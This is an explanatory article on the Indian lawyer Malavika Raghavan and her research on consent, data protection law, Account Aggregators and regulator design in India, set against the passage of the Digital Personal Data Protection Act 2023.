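# Malavika Raghavan on data protection, fintech and AI governance in India

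## Who is Malavika Raghavan, and what has she worked on?

Malavika Raghavan is an Indian lawyer who studies how digital systems affect people on low incomes. She writes about the personal data that lenders and government departments in India hold, the rules for handling it and, more recently, automated decisions. She began her career in the bond markets, then spent four years running a research programme on digital finance, and from there joined the long debate over what kind of data protection law India should have. Parliament passed that law in 2023, but most of it is still not in force.

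### Career

Raghavan studied law at NALSAR, a law university in Hyderabad, qualified in India in 2008 and moved to London to work for the global law firm Allen & Overy. In a first-person account on the University of Michigan's *Malavika Raghavan* page, she describes close to six years there, mostly working on bond issues and structured finance, which packages loans and other assets into securities for investors. The firm also lent her to the Financial Markets Law Committee, which the Bank of England set up, where she worked on legal uncertainty in wholesale markets. She recalls "how impossible it seemed to shelter the average person from the storm" in the years after the financial crisis, and she left in 2014 to find out how large-scale finance was affecting people outside the industry.

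Raghavan then took a master's degree in public policy at Cambridge, joined a social enterprise leadership programme called On Purpose, and worked for two social impact investors, Acumen and Big Society Capital. In 2016 she moved to Dvara Research, an Indian policy institute formerly called the IFMR Finance Foundation. The institute aims to give every individual and enterprise complete access to financial services, according to UNSW's *Designing Regulations for a Rapidly Evolving Financial System in India*. There, in partnership with the Gates Foundation, she founded the Future of Finance Initiative and ran its research, strategy, staff and advocacy until 1 November 2020. The initiative's research agenda covered the effects of removing traditional middlemen from finance, the governance of public digital infrastructure, and financial firms' growing use of consumer data and analytics.

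An expert committee under Justice B.N. Srikrishna, a former Supreme Court judge, wrote India's first draft data protection bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Malavika Raghavan* page, the committee cited research that Raghavan had led in both its White Paper and its final report, and relied on it particularly for the design and enforcement of regulation. LSE's *Malavika Raghavan* page adds that committees of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, have also cited her research. Both statements come from biographical notes, and a citation proves only that a committee found the work useful for some purpose, but few researchers on low-income finance had their work considered by the people drafting the law.

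While at Dvara, she was also a nonresident scholar at Carnegie India. The Carnegie Endowment's *Malavika Raghavan* page lists one event, a December 2018 discussion of how the law defines personal data, and notes that she has since left Carnegie.

Her current positions are hard to confirm because institutions rarely update their staff pages. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank based in Washington, made her its Senior Fellow for India in 2021. Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna, who led its global privacy work, said in the announcement, *FPF announces appointment of Malavika Raghavan as Senior Fellow for India*, that Raghavan would advise it "for the following year". The staff page still listed her as a Senior Fellow in August 2026, but the later of the two posts it credits to her dates from 2022, and her own website does not mention the fellowship, so her current status there is unconfirmed. Sai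 University in India also lists her as visiting law faculty, but its *Malavika Raghavan* page still describes her as head of the Dvara initiative, which she left in 2020, so it does not establish whether she teaches there now.

Raghavan writes on her own site that she has submitted her doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, on "rule of law issues in the automated state". She also writes that in December 2025 she began a research fellowship at University College London on liability for autonomous decision systems. The LSE page still lists her as a doctoral student and gives an earlier, narrower working title about India's direct benefit transfers, the welfare payments the state sends straight to people's bank accounts.

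At Dvara and in her doctorate, Raghavan has studied what happens to people with low incomes and uneven access to technology when lenders and the state rely on their data. In the Michigan account, she places her work within India's "digital divide", which for her includes differences in how much access people have and how well they can use it, as well as the gap between people who are online and people who are not. Someone with a phone and a bank account may still struggle to understand a request for data, or to contest what a lender or a welfare office does with the answer. Her career in finance also explains why she tends to treat lending and welfare together. Loans and welfare payments now depend on many of the same systems, most importantly Aadhaar.

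### Aadhaar and the right to privacy

Aadhaar is India's national digital identity, a twelve-digit number tied to a resident's biometric and demographic data. The government launched it in 2009, and by October 2024 about 1.38 billion people held a number. In a 2010 paper, the government identified the need for a privacy law because of Aadhaar and other large national databases, and an expert committee under Justice A.P. Shah recommended one in 2012. Raghavan recounts in *Are we there yet?*, her 2022 history of the legislation for the Future of Privacy Forum, that three drafts leaked between 2011 and 2014. The effort then stalled in an election year, and nobody revived it.

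In 2012 K.S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge of the Karnataka High Court, petitioned the Supreme Court against making Aadhaar mandatory, and the court eventually heard his case with more than two dozen others. The petitioners argued that Aadhaar infringed their right to privacy, but Supreme Court rulings from 1954 and 1962 were an obstacle to recognising such a right. The court therefore asked a bench of nine judges to decide first whether the right existed.

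On 24 August 2017, in *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy v Union of India*, all nine judges held that the Constitution protects privacy as a fundamental right, including a person's control over information about themselves. They based this right on the Constitution's guarantees of equality, of basic freedoms such as speech, and of life and personal liberty. The court left the question of whether Aadhaar itself was lawful for a later ruling.

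The judgment also did not supply a data protection law. Fundamental rights in India mainly bind the state, so a statute was still needed to set out a private lender's duties to its customers. Roy and Zanfir-Fortuna (2023) recount in *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of India, Explained* that the judges urged the government to create "a carefully structured regime" for personal data. The government had already assured the court, while Aadhaar was under challenge, that it would bring in such a law, according to an account by the Carnegie Endowment (2022). It set up the Srikrishna Committee while the case was still running. Raghavan's history gives the judgment some of the credit for "forcing the hand of the Executive", which seems right if the credit goes to the litigation as a whole and not only to the final ruling.

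### From the 2018 draft to the 2023 Act

The committee's draft, the Personal Data Protection Bill (PDP Bill), never became law. India instead enacted the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 (DPDP Act), which grew out of a fresh draft. In the table below, the dates up to the PDP Bill's withdrawal come from Raghavan's history, and those for the new bill come from *Brave New World* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Clyde & Co. The commencement dates come from the official text of the statute, the Government of India's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023).

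| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2018 | The Srikrishna Committee publishes its final report and the first draft of the PDP Bill |
| December 2019 | The government introduces a revised PDP Bill in the lower house, and a joint committee of both houses takes it up |
| December 2021 | The joint committee reports, proposing more than 80 changes |
| August 2022 | The government withdraws the PDP Bill |
| 18 November 2022 | The information technology ministry releases a new draft, confined to digital data |
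| 3 August 2023 | The government tables an amended version in the lower house |
| 11 August 2023 | The DPDP Act receives the President's assent, after both houses pass it |
| 13 November 2025 | The definitions and the sections establishing a Data Protection Board come into force |
| 13 November 2026 | The rules for registering consent managers, the platforms through which people can give and withdraw consent, come into force |
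| 13 May 2027 | The main duties of organisations and rights of individuals are due to come into force |

When the ministry issued detailed rules in November 2025, the Press Information Bureau's *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025) announced the "full operationalisation" of the Act, although it also described an eighteen-month phase-in. On 1 August 2026, Chaudhary (2026) reported in *India's Data Protection Board* that the regulator still existed only in law, even though courts were already referring litigants to it. The Act might change before its main duties apply, because the Supreme Court is hearing a constitutional challenge to its exemptions for the state, as Anandan (2026) reported in October in *India's GDPR-Inspired Privacy Law Leaves State Power Unchecked*.

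In the meantime, people in India have much weaker protections. Roy and Zanfir-Fortuna describe these as basic safeguards under the older information technology law for limited categories of "sensitive" data, such as health data. These safeguards do little for a borrower or welfare claimant who objects to the use of ordinary personal data.

Under the DPDP Act, a data principal is the person whom personal data are about. The term also includes a child's parents or lawful guardian, and a lawful guardian acting on behalf of a person with a disability. A data fiduciary is the company or public body that decides, alone or with others, why and how to process the data. These terms correspond to "data subject" and "data controller" in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law.

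Two illustrations in the Government of India's text of the Act cover both sides of Raghavan's field. In one, a customer opens a bank account through an app and identifies herself on a video call. She is the data principal and the bank is the data fiduciary. In the other, a pregnant woman enrols for maternity benefits on a government app. The data fiduciary is then the state, because the Act's definition of a "person" includes it. Elsewhere in law, a fiduciary must put another's interests first, as a trustee must. The Act defines a data fiduciary only by who makes the decisions about the data, so the word by itself does not create a duty of loyalty.

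### The 2021 interview

When Raghavan joined the Future of Privacy Forum, the organisation published a short interview with her alongside the announcement. The interview records what she expected at the time, four years after *Puttaswamy*, while the PDP Bill was still before the joint committee.

She called the judgment the turning point of the Indian debate because it made privacy a precondition for enjoying other rights, including free expression and equality. She said it also changed how people discussed digital systems. They had earlier talked about privacy safeguards as obstacles to innovation and efficiency, but builders now had to give these safeguards the same priority as their other aims. She added that the judgment challenged the idea that privacy is "an elite construct" that only wealthy or privileged people deserve, because many of the litigants in the original case came from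 marginalised groups.

This last claim matters most for the rest of her work. If privacy were a luxury, a poor household would lose nothing by trading it for a loan or a subsidy, and there would be little reason to study the trade. But the argument in the interview is limited. Puttaswamy himself was a retired judge, so the point rests on the petitioners who joined him, and people who go to the Supreme Court are unusual whatever their income. Their presence shows that some marginalised people thought privacy worth a constitutional case, but not how widely others shared that view. Dvara Research's work on attitudes to privacy is better evidence of that.

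Raghavan thought India could have a "late-mover advantage in some ways" if it made the right choices, because by legislating after other countries it could copy what had worked for them and avoid their mistakes. She expected the government's economic, geopolitical and national security aims to strongly influence the result. She also took up the Srikrishna Committee's phrase about a "fourth way", distinct from the approaches of the United States, the European Union and China.

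The problem with the late-mover argument is that waiting harms the people whose data lenders and agencies use in the meantime. In 2021, Raghavan saw "a large possibility" that Parliament would pass the data protection law that year, and senior officials had also been saying that passage was imminent. But the joint committee reported only in December 2021, the government withdrew the bill eight months later, and the Act that eventually passed came from a different draft.

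Her 2022 history, written after the withdrawal, is much less hopeful. India now had a constitutional right to privacy but, in her account, no meaningful statute to give it effect. In the interview, she had credited *Puttaswamy* with rebalancing the conversation "overnight". By 2022 she observed that the old arguments setting privacy against innovation and business were coming back, and that decision-makers increasingly saw personal data as a national asset to exploit for growth. The two texts are broadly consistent if the judgment had a more lasting effect on privacy law than on the politics of privacy.

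### Who wrote what

Raghavan co-wrote much of the writing that readers associate with her, and other people wrote some of it. The interview records her own words. The history of the PDP Bill is written in the first person plural, as think-tank posts often are, but the Forum's staff page lists it among her posts, along with an earlier one on India's 2021 rules for online intermediaries and digital media. The page does not list the Forum's explainer on the DPDP Act, which Roy and Zanfir-Fortuna wrote. Raghavan discussed the new Act in September 2023 on an episode of the podcast Serious Privacy, *The Ecstasy and Agony of Privacy in India with Malavika Raghavan* (2023).

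While at Dvara, Raghavan co-wrote pieces including *Building safe consumer data infrastructure in India*, which she wrote with Anubhutie Singh, a policy analyst on her team. The paper analysed India's Account Aggregators, companies that the Reserve Bank licenses to pass a customer's financial data between institutions with the customer's consent.

Dvara Research also answered government consultations in its own name. It is fair to connect Raghavan with submissions from before November 2020, because she directed the institution's work on these questions, but they show its position and are not her personal statements. Similarly, the phrase "research that she led" in her biographies credits her with direction but leaves open who did the writing. Staff at the Future of Finance Initiative sometimes wrote without her. Two of them, Prasad and Chugh, argued in the Indian outlet ThePrint for strong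 data rights and a regulator independent of government and industry. Raghavan's name is not on their article, but it is evidence of what the initiative's researchers thought about the law.

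## Why did she think consent was not enough, and what did she propose?

Privacy law in most countries relies on notice and consent, meaning a company describes how it will use a person's data and the person agrees. Raghavan objected that this gives little protection to someone who cannot understand the description or cannot realistically refuse. In their writing on Account Aggregators, she and Singh called consent necessary but insufficient. She wanted to keep it, but also to give lenders and other data fiduciaries duties that apply regardless of what the customer has agreed to.

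### The 2017 interviews

Between September and November 2017, Raghavan's team at Dvara Research studied how ordinary Indians think about their personal data. They ran the study, *Privacy on the Line*, with the design arm of Dalberg, a consultancy, and the Consultative Group to Assist the Poor (CGAP), a global partnership for financial inclusion. Raghavan and two colleagues, Chugh and Aggarwal, wrote it up for general readers in an article for The Quint, *Indians Don’t Care About Privacy Of Personal Data, Right?*.

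The researchers spoke to 50 people, 30 men and 20 women, in Maharashtra, Uttarakhand, Tamil Nadu and Delhi, half of them in urban areas and half in rural ones. (Dalberg gives the total as "close to 50 people and experts", so the number of ordinary respondents may be a little lower.) They used human-centred design, which combines in-depth interviews with observation of people in their own surroundings. Researchers using this method often seek out "extreme users", who feel a common difficulty more sharply than others. For example, interviews with people who could not read suggested that consent requests should use speech, pictures or video, which the researchers found literate people preferred too.

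Respondents were surprised to learn that service providers could pass their information to third parties, and wanted to be told when this happened. Many knew they could not understand the terms they agreed to, and asked for visual explanations they could follow without help. Most had experienced fraud, often from callers impersonating someone else, and did not know how to protect themselves or where to complain. They wanted an easy route to redress and full compensation if a breach harmed them.

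Women were especially exposed to damage to their reputations, and many protected themselves by not sharing phone numbers or photographs. Weak data protection thus led them to give up the benefit of a service, a loss that would not appear in any record of data breaches because it happened before anything could leak.

One respondent, a woman in an Uttarakhand village whom the article calls Sulekha, refused to put a price on her identity documents and phone number. She would share them only with a guarantee against misuse, which a better consent form would not give her. Dalberg reports that others felt similarly and expected the government to make laws that protected them automatically. But they also wanted to give consent, to have some control, so the interviews do not support dropping consent.

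The 2017 study's fifty interviews help explain why people worry about privacy, but they cannot show what share of Indians hold any of these views, particularly when the method favours unusual people. The article mostly reports "many" or "most" without counts. People may also sound more careful about privacy in an interview than they are when using their phones. A later survey of 2,178 users of digital financial services in four states found that borrowers knew about the privacy risks but did little to avoid them, according to WebJosh's *Digital credit users aware of privacy concerns*.

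### What people gave up to protect their data

CGAP later tested these attitudes with real money, in work that was not Raghavan's. CGAP's *Data Privacy Concerns Influence Financial Behaviors in India, Kenya* reports that 52 per cent of low-income customers in Kenya chose the more expensive of two loans because it protected their privacy better. The average participant was willing to pay roughly double the interest rate for better protection.

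The Indian experiment used Eko, a company that lets people send money home by depositing cash at a small shop. Customers could pay the usual fee, or get Rs 20 off for letting Eko use data such as their phone number and location for marketing. For about two-thirds of customers, Rs 20 was between a quarter and two-thirds of the fee. CGAP collected choices from 210 customers before the Covid-19 lockdowns and 632 during them. Most refused the discount in both periods. People sending the smallest amounts were the least likely to take it, although it would have cut their fee by the largest proportion.

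CGAP reads this as proof that poor people place a financial value on privacy. That is plausible, but some customers seem to have suspected a trick. "Something or the other happens with poor people," one said. People also tend to carry on as usual when an offer is unfamiliar, and refusing let them do that. CGAP does not report the exact share who refused. Still, the result seems inconsistent with the idea that poor customers will hand over their data for any small saving.

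More customers took the discount during the lockdowns, most commonly because they needed the money. Part of the increase may be because the second group included North Indian customers, who were more willing to accept. But one person pointed out that Rs 20 would buy a kilogram of vegetables. A customer who needs the money may understand the offer and still have little freedom to refuse it.

### The argument against relying on consent

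Raghavan and Singh set out their reasoning in the first of two posts that Tech Law Forum, a student-run site at NALSAR, published on 30 December 2019. Others had made most of the points before. Together, the points explain how a person can care about her data and still agree to terms that harm her.

Few people read privacy notices, because there are too many of them. David Medine, a consultant to CGAP, wrote in *Data Protection*, a post for the Center for Global Development, that reading the policy of every website a person visits would take 76 days a year. Those who do read the policies may not understand them. When researchers gave Indian college and law students an open-book test on the policies of five popular websites, the students got half the answers wrong. A first-time borrower may have to read a similar document in a second language on a small screen.

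Even a customer who understands the terms usually cannot change them. Raghavan and Singh describe a "take it or leave it" choice, in which refusing the terms means losing the service. That loss is serious for someone who urgently needs a loan.

The harm is also hard to foresee. Personal data are intangible, and the damage may come years later from a use that nobody mentioned at the start. Raghavan and Singh draw on the economist Alessandro Acquisti's work on "immediate gratification bias", the tendency to give the present too much weight relative to all later periods. Suppose sharing data brings a borrower Rs 20 today and later harms that she would, on reflection, value at Rs 30. If she counts everything in the future at half its value, the harm feels like Rs 15 and she agrees. She may repeat this with dozens of apps without considering the combined risk.

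The company chooses how to use the data and keeps most of the gain. If the customer's consent is the main legal safeguard, the risk shifts to her, although she knows the least about it and has the least power to reduce it.

This is a strong argument, but its parts call for different remedies. Shorter notices in local languages would help people understand what they are agreeing to, but would do nothing for a borrower who has no other lender. Most customers in the Eko experiment turned down cash in hand, which also fits poorly with the point about immediate gratification. They likely did so partly because the offer was simple and refusing it cost only Rs 20. People may choose carefully under those conditions, but loan apps rarely provide them.

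Some critics of current practice therefore want to fix consent. In *Tech Tools to Facilitate and Manage Consent*, a report for the Internet Democracy Project, Jain (2021) argues that consent can work if companies ask for it separately for each purpose, let people negotiate and make it easy to withdraw. Raghavan could accept all of that, but her emphasis differs because she expects even well-designed consent to leave people exposed.

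### Duties that consent cannot waive

In their post, Raghavan and Singh ask for "strong accountability systems and access controls that operate independent of consent", but they do not turn this into a legal standard there. Two standards that would meet this need are fair and reasonable processing and the legitimate purpose test. The wording of the test below is CGAP's, not Raghavan's.

A duty of fair and reasonable processing requires a data fiduciary to handle data fairly even when the person has consented. Under such a duty, a lender could not defend an unfair use of a borrower's data by showing that the borrower had agreed to it. The 2019 version of the PDP Bill included this duty and also required organisations to ensure the individual's privacy.

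The legitimate purpose test limits what an organisation may use data for, even if the customer consents to more. In CGAP's *India’s Proposed Data Protection Bill Breaks from Notice and Consent*, permitted uses must be "compatible, consistent and beneficial to consumers". They include servicing an account, processing a payment, collecting a debt and keeping a system secure. Companies could use data more widely if they first removed identifying details robustly enough to reduce the risk of harm.

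CGAP also supports a fiduciary duty, under which companies must always act in the interests of the people whose data they hold. It argued that the bill's fairness clause created this duty, and that the clause limiting data to uses a person "would reasonably expect" amounted to a legitimate purpose test.

Both readings are generous. A customer may expect an app to sell her details and still not benefit from the sale. A lender can treat a borrower fairly without putting her interests above its own, which a fiduciary must do. Jain notes that the 2019 bill required organisations to act in people's best interests only when handling children's data.

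### An illustration: the contact list

Suppose a loan app asks a borrower for access to every contact on her phone. This invented example leaves out any rules specific to lending apps.

If consent is the only requirement, the lender only has to get a tap on "agree" below a notice that the app will use contacts "to assess and manage your loan". The borrower needs the money, so she taps. When she misses a payment three months later, the lender calls her brother and her employer. It points to the notice as justification, although her contacts never agreed to anything.

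If the lender owes a duty of fair and reasonable processing, the borrower's tap to consent is not enough. A regulator can ask whether the lender needed several hundred phone numbers when one or two references would have done, and whether it was fair to tell her employer about the debt. The lender would probably lose on both points. Much would depend on whether the regulator investigated before the calls or only after a complaint.

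The legitimate purpose test depends on how the data is used. Selling the list to advertisers clearly fails, because it has nothing to do with the loan. Calling the borrower's relatives is harder to judge, since debt collection is on CGAP's own list of permitted purposes. Her best argument is that the calls do not benefit her, but neither does most debt collection. A strict fiduciary duty is also hard to apply, because a lender cannot put a borrower's interests first in every respect and still demand repayment. Fairness seems the better standard for the calls, and legitimate purpose for the sale to advertisers.

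The example also shows why critics call these standards vague. Companies want to know in advance what they may do, but "fair" and "beneficial" leave much to the judgment of whoever decides the case. A regulator can reduce the uncertainty by publishing examples and ruling on common practices such as this one. That takes time and a capable regulator, though, and small lenders would face doubtful cases until then.

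The other objection is that such tests override people's choices. *Data Empowerment And Protection Architecture* (DEPA), a 2020 draft from the government's policy think tank, NITI Aayog, sets out the Indian design for consent-based data sharing. It starts from the premise that individuals are the best judges of how to use their data. The problem it identifies is that people do not benefit from their own data, not that companies do. Some of Eko's customers would agree, because they liked the discount and wanted to hear about new offers. A strict purpose test might have stopped them from taking the deal.

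Defenders of the tests should admit that this loss is real. Their best reply is that the rules remove only certain options, as safety standards do for other products, and leave the rest to the customer. That works well for uses hardly anyone would knowingly accept, such as calls to an employer, but less well for marketing, where reasonable people disagree. Even the DEPA draft says consent "cannot be the only backstop", so the dispute is largely about how much the other safeguards should do.

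### Account Aggregators

India has since built a large financial system around consent. The Reserve Bank created the rules for Account Aggregators in September 2016, and the network launched in September 2021. Jain's report describes how it works. In outline, a request for a borrower's bank statements goes through these steps:

1. The borrower registers with an aggregator using her name and mobile number. The aggregator finds the accounts linked to that number, and she chooses which to connect.
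2. The lender sends a request through the aggregator, stating which data it wants, the purpose and when the permission expires. It may ask to view the data, store them, check a fact or receive a continuing stream.
3. The borrower approves or refuses.
4. If she approves, the aggregator passes her consent to the bank.
5. The bank encrypts the statements so that only the lender can open them, and sends them through the aggregator, which cannot read them.

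The Reserve Bank justifies the system mainly as a way to improve access to credit. In the speech *Regulatory framework for account aggregators*, Deputy Governor Rao (2021) explained that small firms often lack collateral and keep their financial records with several institutions. An aggregator can deliver those records quickly and directly from the source, without tampering. Rao added that customers had "full control" over what they shared, and that explicit consent, audit trails and unreadable data would largely settle privacy concerns.

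Raghavan and Singh accepted much of the economic case. They cited official figures from 2008 showing that transaction costs on small loans were 12.95 per cent of the loan at one bank and 8.62 per cent at another. But they thought borrowers would gain financially only if lenders passed on the savings or used the data to offer more suitable products. They praised the system for appearing to take privacy seriously, unlike India's earlier large data projects. However, they warned against relying on consent alone, and pointed out that a system designed for smartphones could fail the many Indians with basic phones and poor connections. Their second post compared the technical standards with the principles of "privacy by design", the practice of building safeguards into a system from the start.

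She and Singh returned to the subject in *Regulation of information flows as Central Bank functions*, a paper for a central banking conference in November 2020. According to Jain's summary, they questioned whether aggregators were financial companies, since moving data is not a financial activity, and whether the Reserve Bank had the mandate to regulate data flows. As recently as 2026, an article on SCC Online, an Indian legal site, described the overlap between the Reserve Bank's rules and the DPDP Act as a "regulatory paradox".

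Raghavan's sharpest criticism, made in an interview for Jain's report, was that the Reserve Bank's rules placed no restrictions on how firms could use the data they obtained. This is slightly too strong, because one rule forbids any use that the consent request does not specify. But the lender writes that request. Founders and engineers told Jain that the terms for loans would probably be fixed in advance, so a borrower would have to accept a broad purpose or go without the loan. The rule therefore does little to make the terms fair.

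Jain found other gaps. Borrowers could not see the data before the bank sent it, or correct mistakes. Each user needed her own phone number, which excluded many women who share one. No technical tool could check what a lender did with the data once it had the data, and one of the system's architects admitted that the system had no good way to stop lenders from collecting too much. Kapoor (2023) was much more favourable, judging in *Operationalizing Privacy by Design* that the framework embodied privacy by design "exceptionally". Both assessments can be right, if the channel is secure and the weakness lies with the firms that receive the data.

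Early adoption was slow. In *Nurturing a User-Driven Governance Entity*, a report written before the DPDP Act, the Indian think tank Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy put the number of users at 4.76 million at most, about 0.3 per cent of the population. Vidhi blamed a lack of trust, awareness and clear benefits for consumers, and recommended a data protection law and a new governing body in which users would have a voice.

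The network has grown much larger since then. Customers had linked 120 million accounts by December 2024, up from 39 million a year earlier, according to CGAP's *Convenience Drives Rapid Adoption of Account Aggregators in India*. Lenders had by then used the network to issue more than $10 billion in loans, half of that between April and September 2024. SCC Online reports 252.88 million users by December 2025, but the two counts may not be comparable because one person can link several accounts.

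These figures address Vidhi's worry about adoption better than they address Raghavan's worry about consent. In a 2024 survey of 1,860 smartphone users, CGAP (2025) found that only 30 per cent of those who had not used the system for a loan had heard of it. The survey left out people without smartphones, whom Raghavan and Singh feared the system would miss.

Firms have also found uses well beyond lending. *Prevalent Use Cases in the AA Ecosystem* (2025), a list by the industry's own body, Sahamati, includes monitoring the share trading of key employees and their relatives to prevent insider dealing. The purpose may be legitimate, but an employee is hardly free to refuse, and her relatives may agree only to protect her job.

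Even supporters of the account aggregator system now want tighter control over the firms that receive the data. Rahul Matthan, a lawyer who has worked on India's public digital systems, has long promoted this one. *Give the account aggregator system a privacy upgrade* (Matthan, 2024) proposes using software to enforce the privacy law on those firms.

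## What did she want from India's data protection law, and what did India enact?

A duty that a borrower cannot sign away does little good unless someone enforces it, so Raghavan's team at Dvara Research paid close attention to the proposed regulator. They wanted it to be independent of the government and to focus on the organisations whose failures would do the most damage. They also wanted the law to bind the state. The DPDP Act meets some of these demands, but it gives the state wide exemptions and the regulator limited powers. By mid-November 2026, the regulator still had no members.

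### The Srikrishna Committee's proposal

The committee's 2017 White Paper compared three models of enforcement: command and control, in which the state sets rules and punishes violations; self-regulation by industry; and co-regulation, which combines the two. An article in Asia Times called the discussion "sorely incomplete". In its final report, *A Free and Fair Digital Economy* (July 2018), the committee recommended an independent Data Protection Authority with broad powers to regulate and enforce, according to The Legal Quorum, a law site. It also proposed giving people the right to see, correct, move and erase their data.

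It is unclear how much of the proposal came from Dvara. The biographical note credits Raghavan's team with influencing the committee on these questions but does not identify the passages. The committee also had other models to draw on, since European privacy law already required independent regulators.

### How risk-based supervision works

A data protection regulator oversees an unusually wide range of organisations. As Prasad and Chugh pointed out, India's would have to cover banks, capital markets, social media companies and even local grocery shops. Violations are also hard to detect, because a person who starts getting fraudulent calls rarely knows which company lost her number. A regulator that only imposes fines after a breach will miss most violations and respond late to the rest.

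Risk-based supervision is meant to deal with this. The abstract for a March 2019 seminar in Delhi describes one such model, but the notice names only Young (2019), a fellow at the American think tank New America. It mentions neither Raghavan nor Dvara, so it does not establish that she wrote the model. The general approach was certainly her team's, since Prasad and Chugh recommended it too. It works roughly like this:

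1. The regulator ranks organisations by the risk they would pose, to individuals and to the wider system, if someone breached the personal data they hold.
2. It supervises the riskiest ones before anything goes wrong, for example by checking their security and asking why they need the data they collect.
3. When it finds a problem, it chooses from a range of tools. In the academic literature, "responsive" regulation usually means starting with advice or a warning, moving to a binding order if the organisation does not improve, and keeping heavy fines for serious or repeated violations.
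4. It coordinates with the regulators of particular industries, such as the Reserve Bank for lenders.

As an invented example of how the ranking might work, suppose a shop keeps 300 customers' phone numbers and has a 10 per cent chance of leaking them in a given year. It would expose an average of 30 people a year. A loan app with two million borrowers and a 1 per cent chance of a leak would expose an average of 20,000, and it holds bank statements as well as phone numbers. The regulator should visit the app first, although the shop is ten times as likely to have a breach.

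The model is hard to apply because the regulator must know what data each organisation holds before it can rank them, and the worst firms have the least reason to disclose this. Ranking by size would be easier, but a lending app with a dozen staff can hold data on a million people. The model also does little for someone whose details leak from a low-ranked firm, who would still need a working complaints system.

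### Dvara's objections to the 2019 bill

The government introduced its own version of the PDP Bill in December 2019. Dvara Research responded on 3 March 2020 with a 65-page submission, *Comments to the Joint Parliamentary Committee (JPC) on the Personal Data Protection*. Raghavan was running the Future of Finance Initiative at the time, but the submission's author is Dvara Research.

Dvara had seven objections to the bill. It wanted stronger protections for users and an overarching duty of fair and reasonable processing, binding both data fiduciaries and the contractors that process data for them. It asked for transitional provisions to make clear when the law applied. It also wanted the bill to exclude non-personal data (data that do not identify anyone), which the government would have been able to make businesses hand over. The other three objections were about the regulator, the state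 and the concept of harm, and they matter most for people on low incomes.

Dvara warned that changes to the regulator's design could limit its "independence, accountability and effectiveness". The 2018 draft had given the Chief Justice of India, or another Supreme Court judge, a seat on the panel that would select the regulator's members. The 2019 bill filled the panel entirely with senior civil servants. A regulator chosen by civil servants may hesitate to investigate government departments, which hold some of the largest collections of personal data in the country.

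The 2019 bill would have left even a brave regulator with little power over many departments, because it allowed the central government to exempt any of its agencies from any or all of the law by order. A welfare claimant cannot switch to another welfare office, so an exemption could remove her only protection. Exemptions would also undermine risk-based supervision, because an accurate ranking of risks would put several government databases near the top.

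Dvara argued that rights and duties under the 2019 bill should not depend on "harm". The bill required an organisation to report a breach to the regulator only if the breach was likely to harm someone. A person could complain about a violation only if it had harmed her or was likely to.

Suppose a lender leaks a borrower's identity documents and someone uses them two years later to take out a loan in her name. She cannot show any loss when the leak happens, and she probably cannot trace the later fraud to the lender. Meanwhile, the lender has decided for itself whether the leak was likely to harm anyone, and it has an interest in deciding that it was not. The condition therefore puts most of the burden on the borrower, who has the least information.

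### The case for a narrower law

Other Indian researchers thought the whole project was too ambitious. Anirudh Burman made this argument in the most detail in Carnegie India's *Will India's Proposed Data Protection Law Protect Privacy and Promote Growth?* (2020). He agreed with Raghavan that consent was a poor safeguard, and with Dvara that the bill gave the state too much freedom, but he reached nearly the opposite conclusion about what the law should do.

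Burman objected that the bill was preventive, regulating how every business collected and used data whether or not anyone was harmed. India had about 63 million enterprises, only about 4,000 of them large, so most of the cost would fall on small firms. He expected a regulator with such a broad mandate to struggle to hire and train enough capable staff. It would then regulate too little, defeating the law's purpose, or too much, burdening firms that were trying to comply. He wanted a narrow law that protected people from actual injury.

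Suyash Rai had raised similar concerns in *A Pragmatic Approach to Data Protection* (The Leap Blog, 2018), before the Srikrishna Committee reported. He observed that many participants in the debate wanted an even more comprehensive law, and urged them to consider regulatory capacity and the economics of regulation. In a related note for the National Institute of Public Finance and Policy (NIPFP) in Delhi, he argued that the law should produce good results in the long run "even if it disappoints some activists in the short run". He also listed enforcement against government organisations as a separate problem.

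Risk-based supervision partly addresses this. If a regulator could examine 500 organisations a year, it would need more than 120,000 years to visit all of India's enterprises, but only eight to visit the large ones. No regulator tries to inspect everyone, and Prasad and Chugh wanted India's to do its job "with the least amount of state capacity". *How India Can Take a Strategic Approach to Data Protection* (2021), published later by Burman's own institution, Carnegie India, similarly recommended that the regulator concentrate some of its effort on particular sectors, such as those that handle sensitive data, lack good regulation, or could harm vulnerable people.

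Better targeting does not answer Burman's point about cost. A small shop that takes orders through an app must obey the law even if no inspector ever comes, so it has to pay for legal advice or ignore the law and hope not to be caught. Lighter duties for small, low-risk firms would help more, although someone would still have to make sure that small loan apps did not qualify for them.

Burman and Dvara disagree more deeply about harm, but on a narrower point than it first appears. Burman would make injury the focus of the law, while Dvara refused to make people's rights depend on it. A regulator can use likely harm to decide what to investigate first without using it to decide who may complain. That seems better for low-income borrowers, who often find out about an injury late. But the regulator would have to handle many complaints about minor violations, the kind of burden Burman feared.

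### Executive power and the withdrawn bill

Raghavan's concern about government power extended beyond the PDP Bill. On 25 February 2021 the government issued new rules for digital news publishers and online intermediaries, the websites and apps that carry other people's content. The Future of Privacy Forum's *India* (2021), a post by a colleague, describes the rules. Intermediaries had to take down content within 36 hours of an order from a court or government agency. Large messaging services had to be able to identify the first sender of a message, which is hard to reconcile with end-to-end encryption.

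The government did all this using its existing powers under the Information Technology Act 2000, so Parliament did not have to pass a new law. Raghavan objected to this in an article for The Indian Express, where, according to the same post, she called for broader public engagement and legislation. The subtitle of her own post for the Forum, *India's new Intermediary & Digital Media Rules*, similarly presented the rules as an extension of the executive's power.

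Her worry still looks justified. In April 2026, Human Rights Watch's *India Proposed Rules to Expand Online Censorship* criticised draft amendments to the same rules. The amendments would treat ordinary users who comment on the news much like registered publishers, so the government was again proposing to make a major change to people's rights through rules.

In her 2022 history for the Future of Privacy Forum, Raghavan tried to explain why the government had withdrawn the PDP Bill. The official reason was that the joint committee had suggested too many changes. She was sceptical, because commentators thought the government could have adopted many of them if it had wanted to. She looked for an explanation in the unresolved disputes.

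One was about data localisation, or requiring companies to keep data inside the country. Under the 2019 bill, companies could send "sensitive" data abroad for processing only with government approval and the person's explicit consent, and could hardly ever send "critical" data abroad. Global companies disliked this, and the United States Trade Representative criticised the bill in a 2022 report.

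The bill had also become part of the government's wider dispute with large American platforms. Later versions added special oversight of social media companies, although the government was already reconsidering their protection from liability for what users post.

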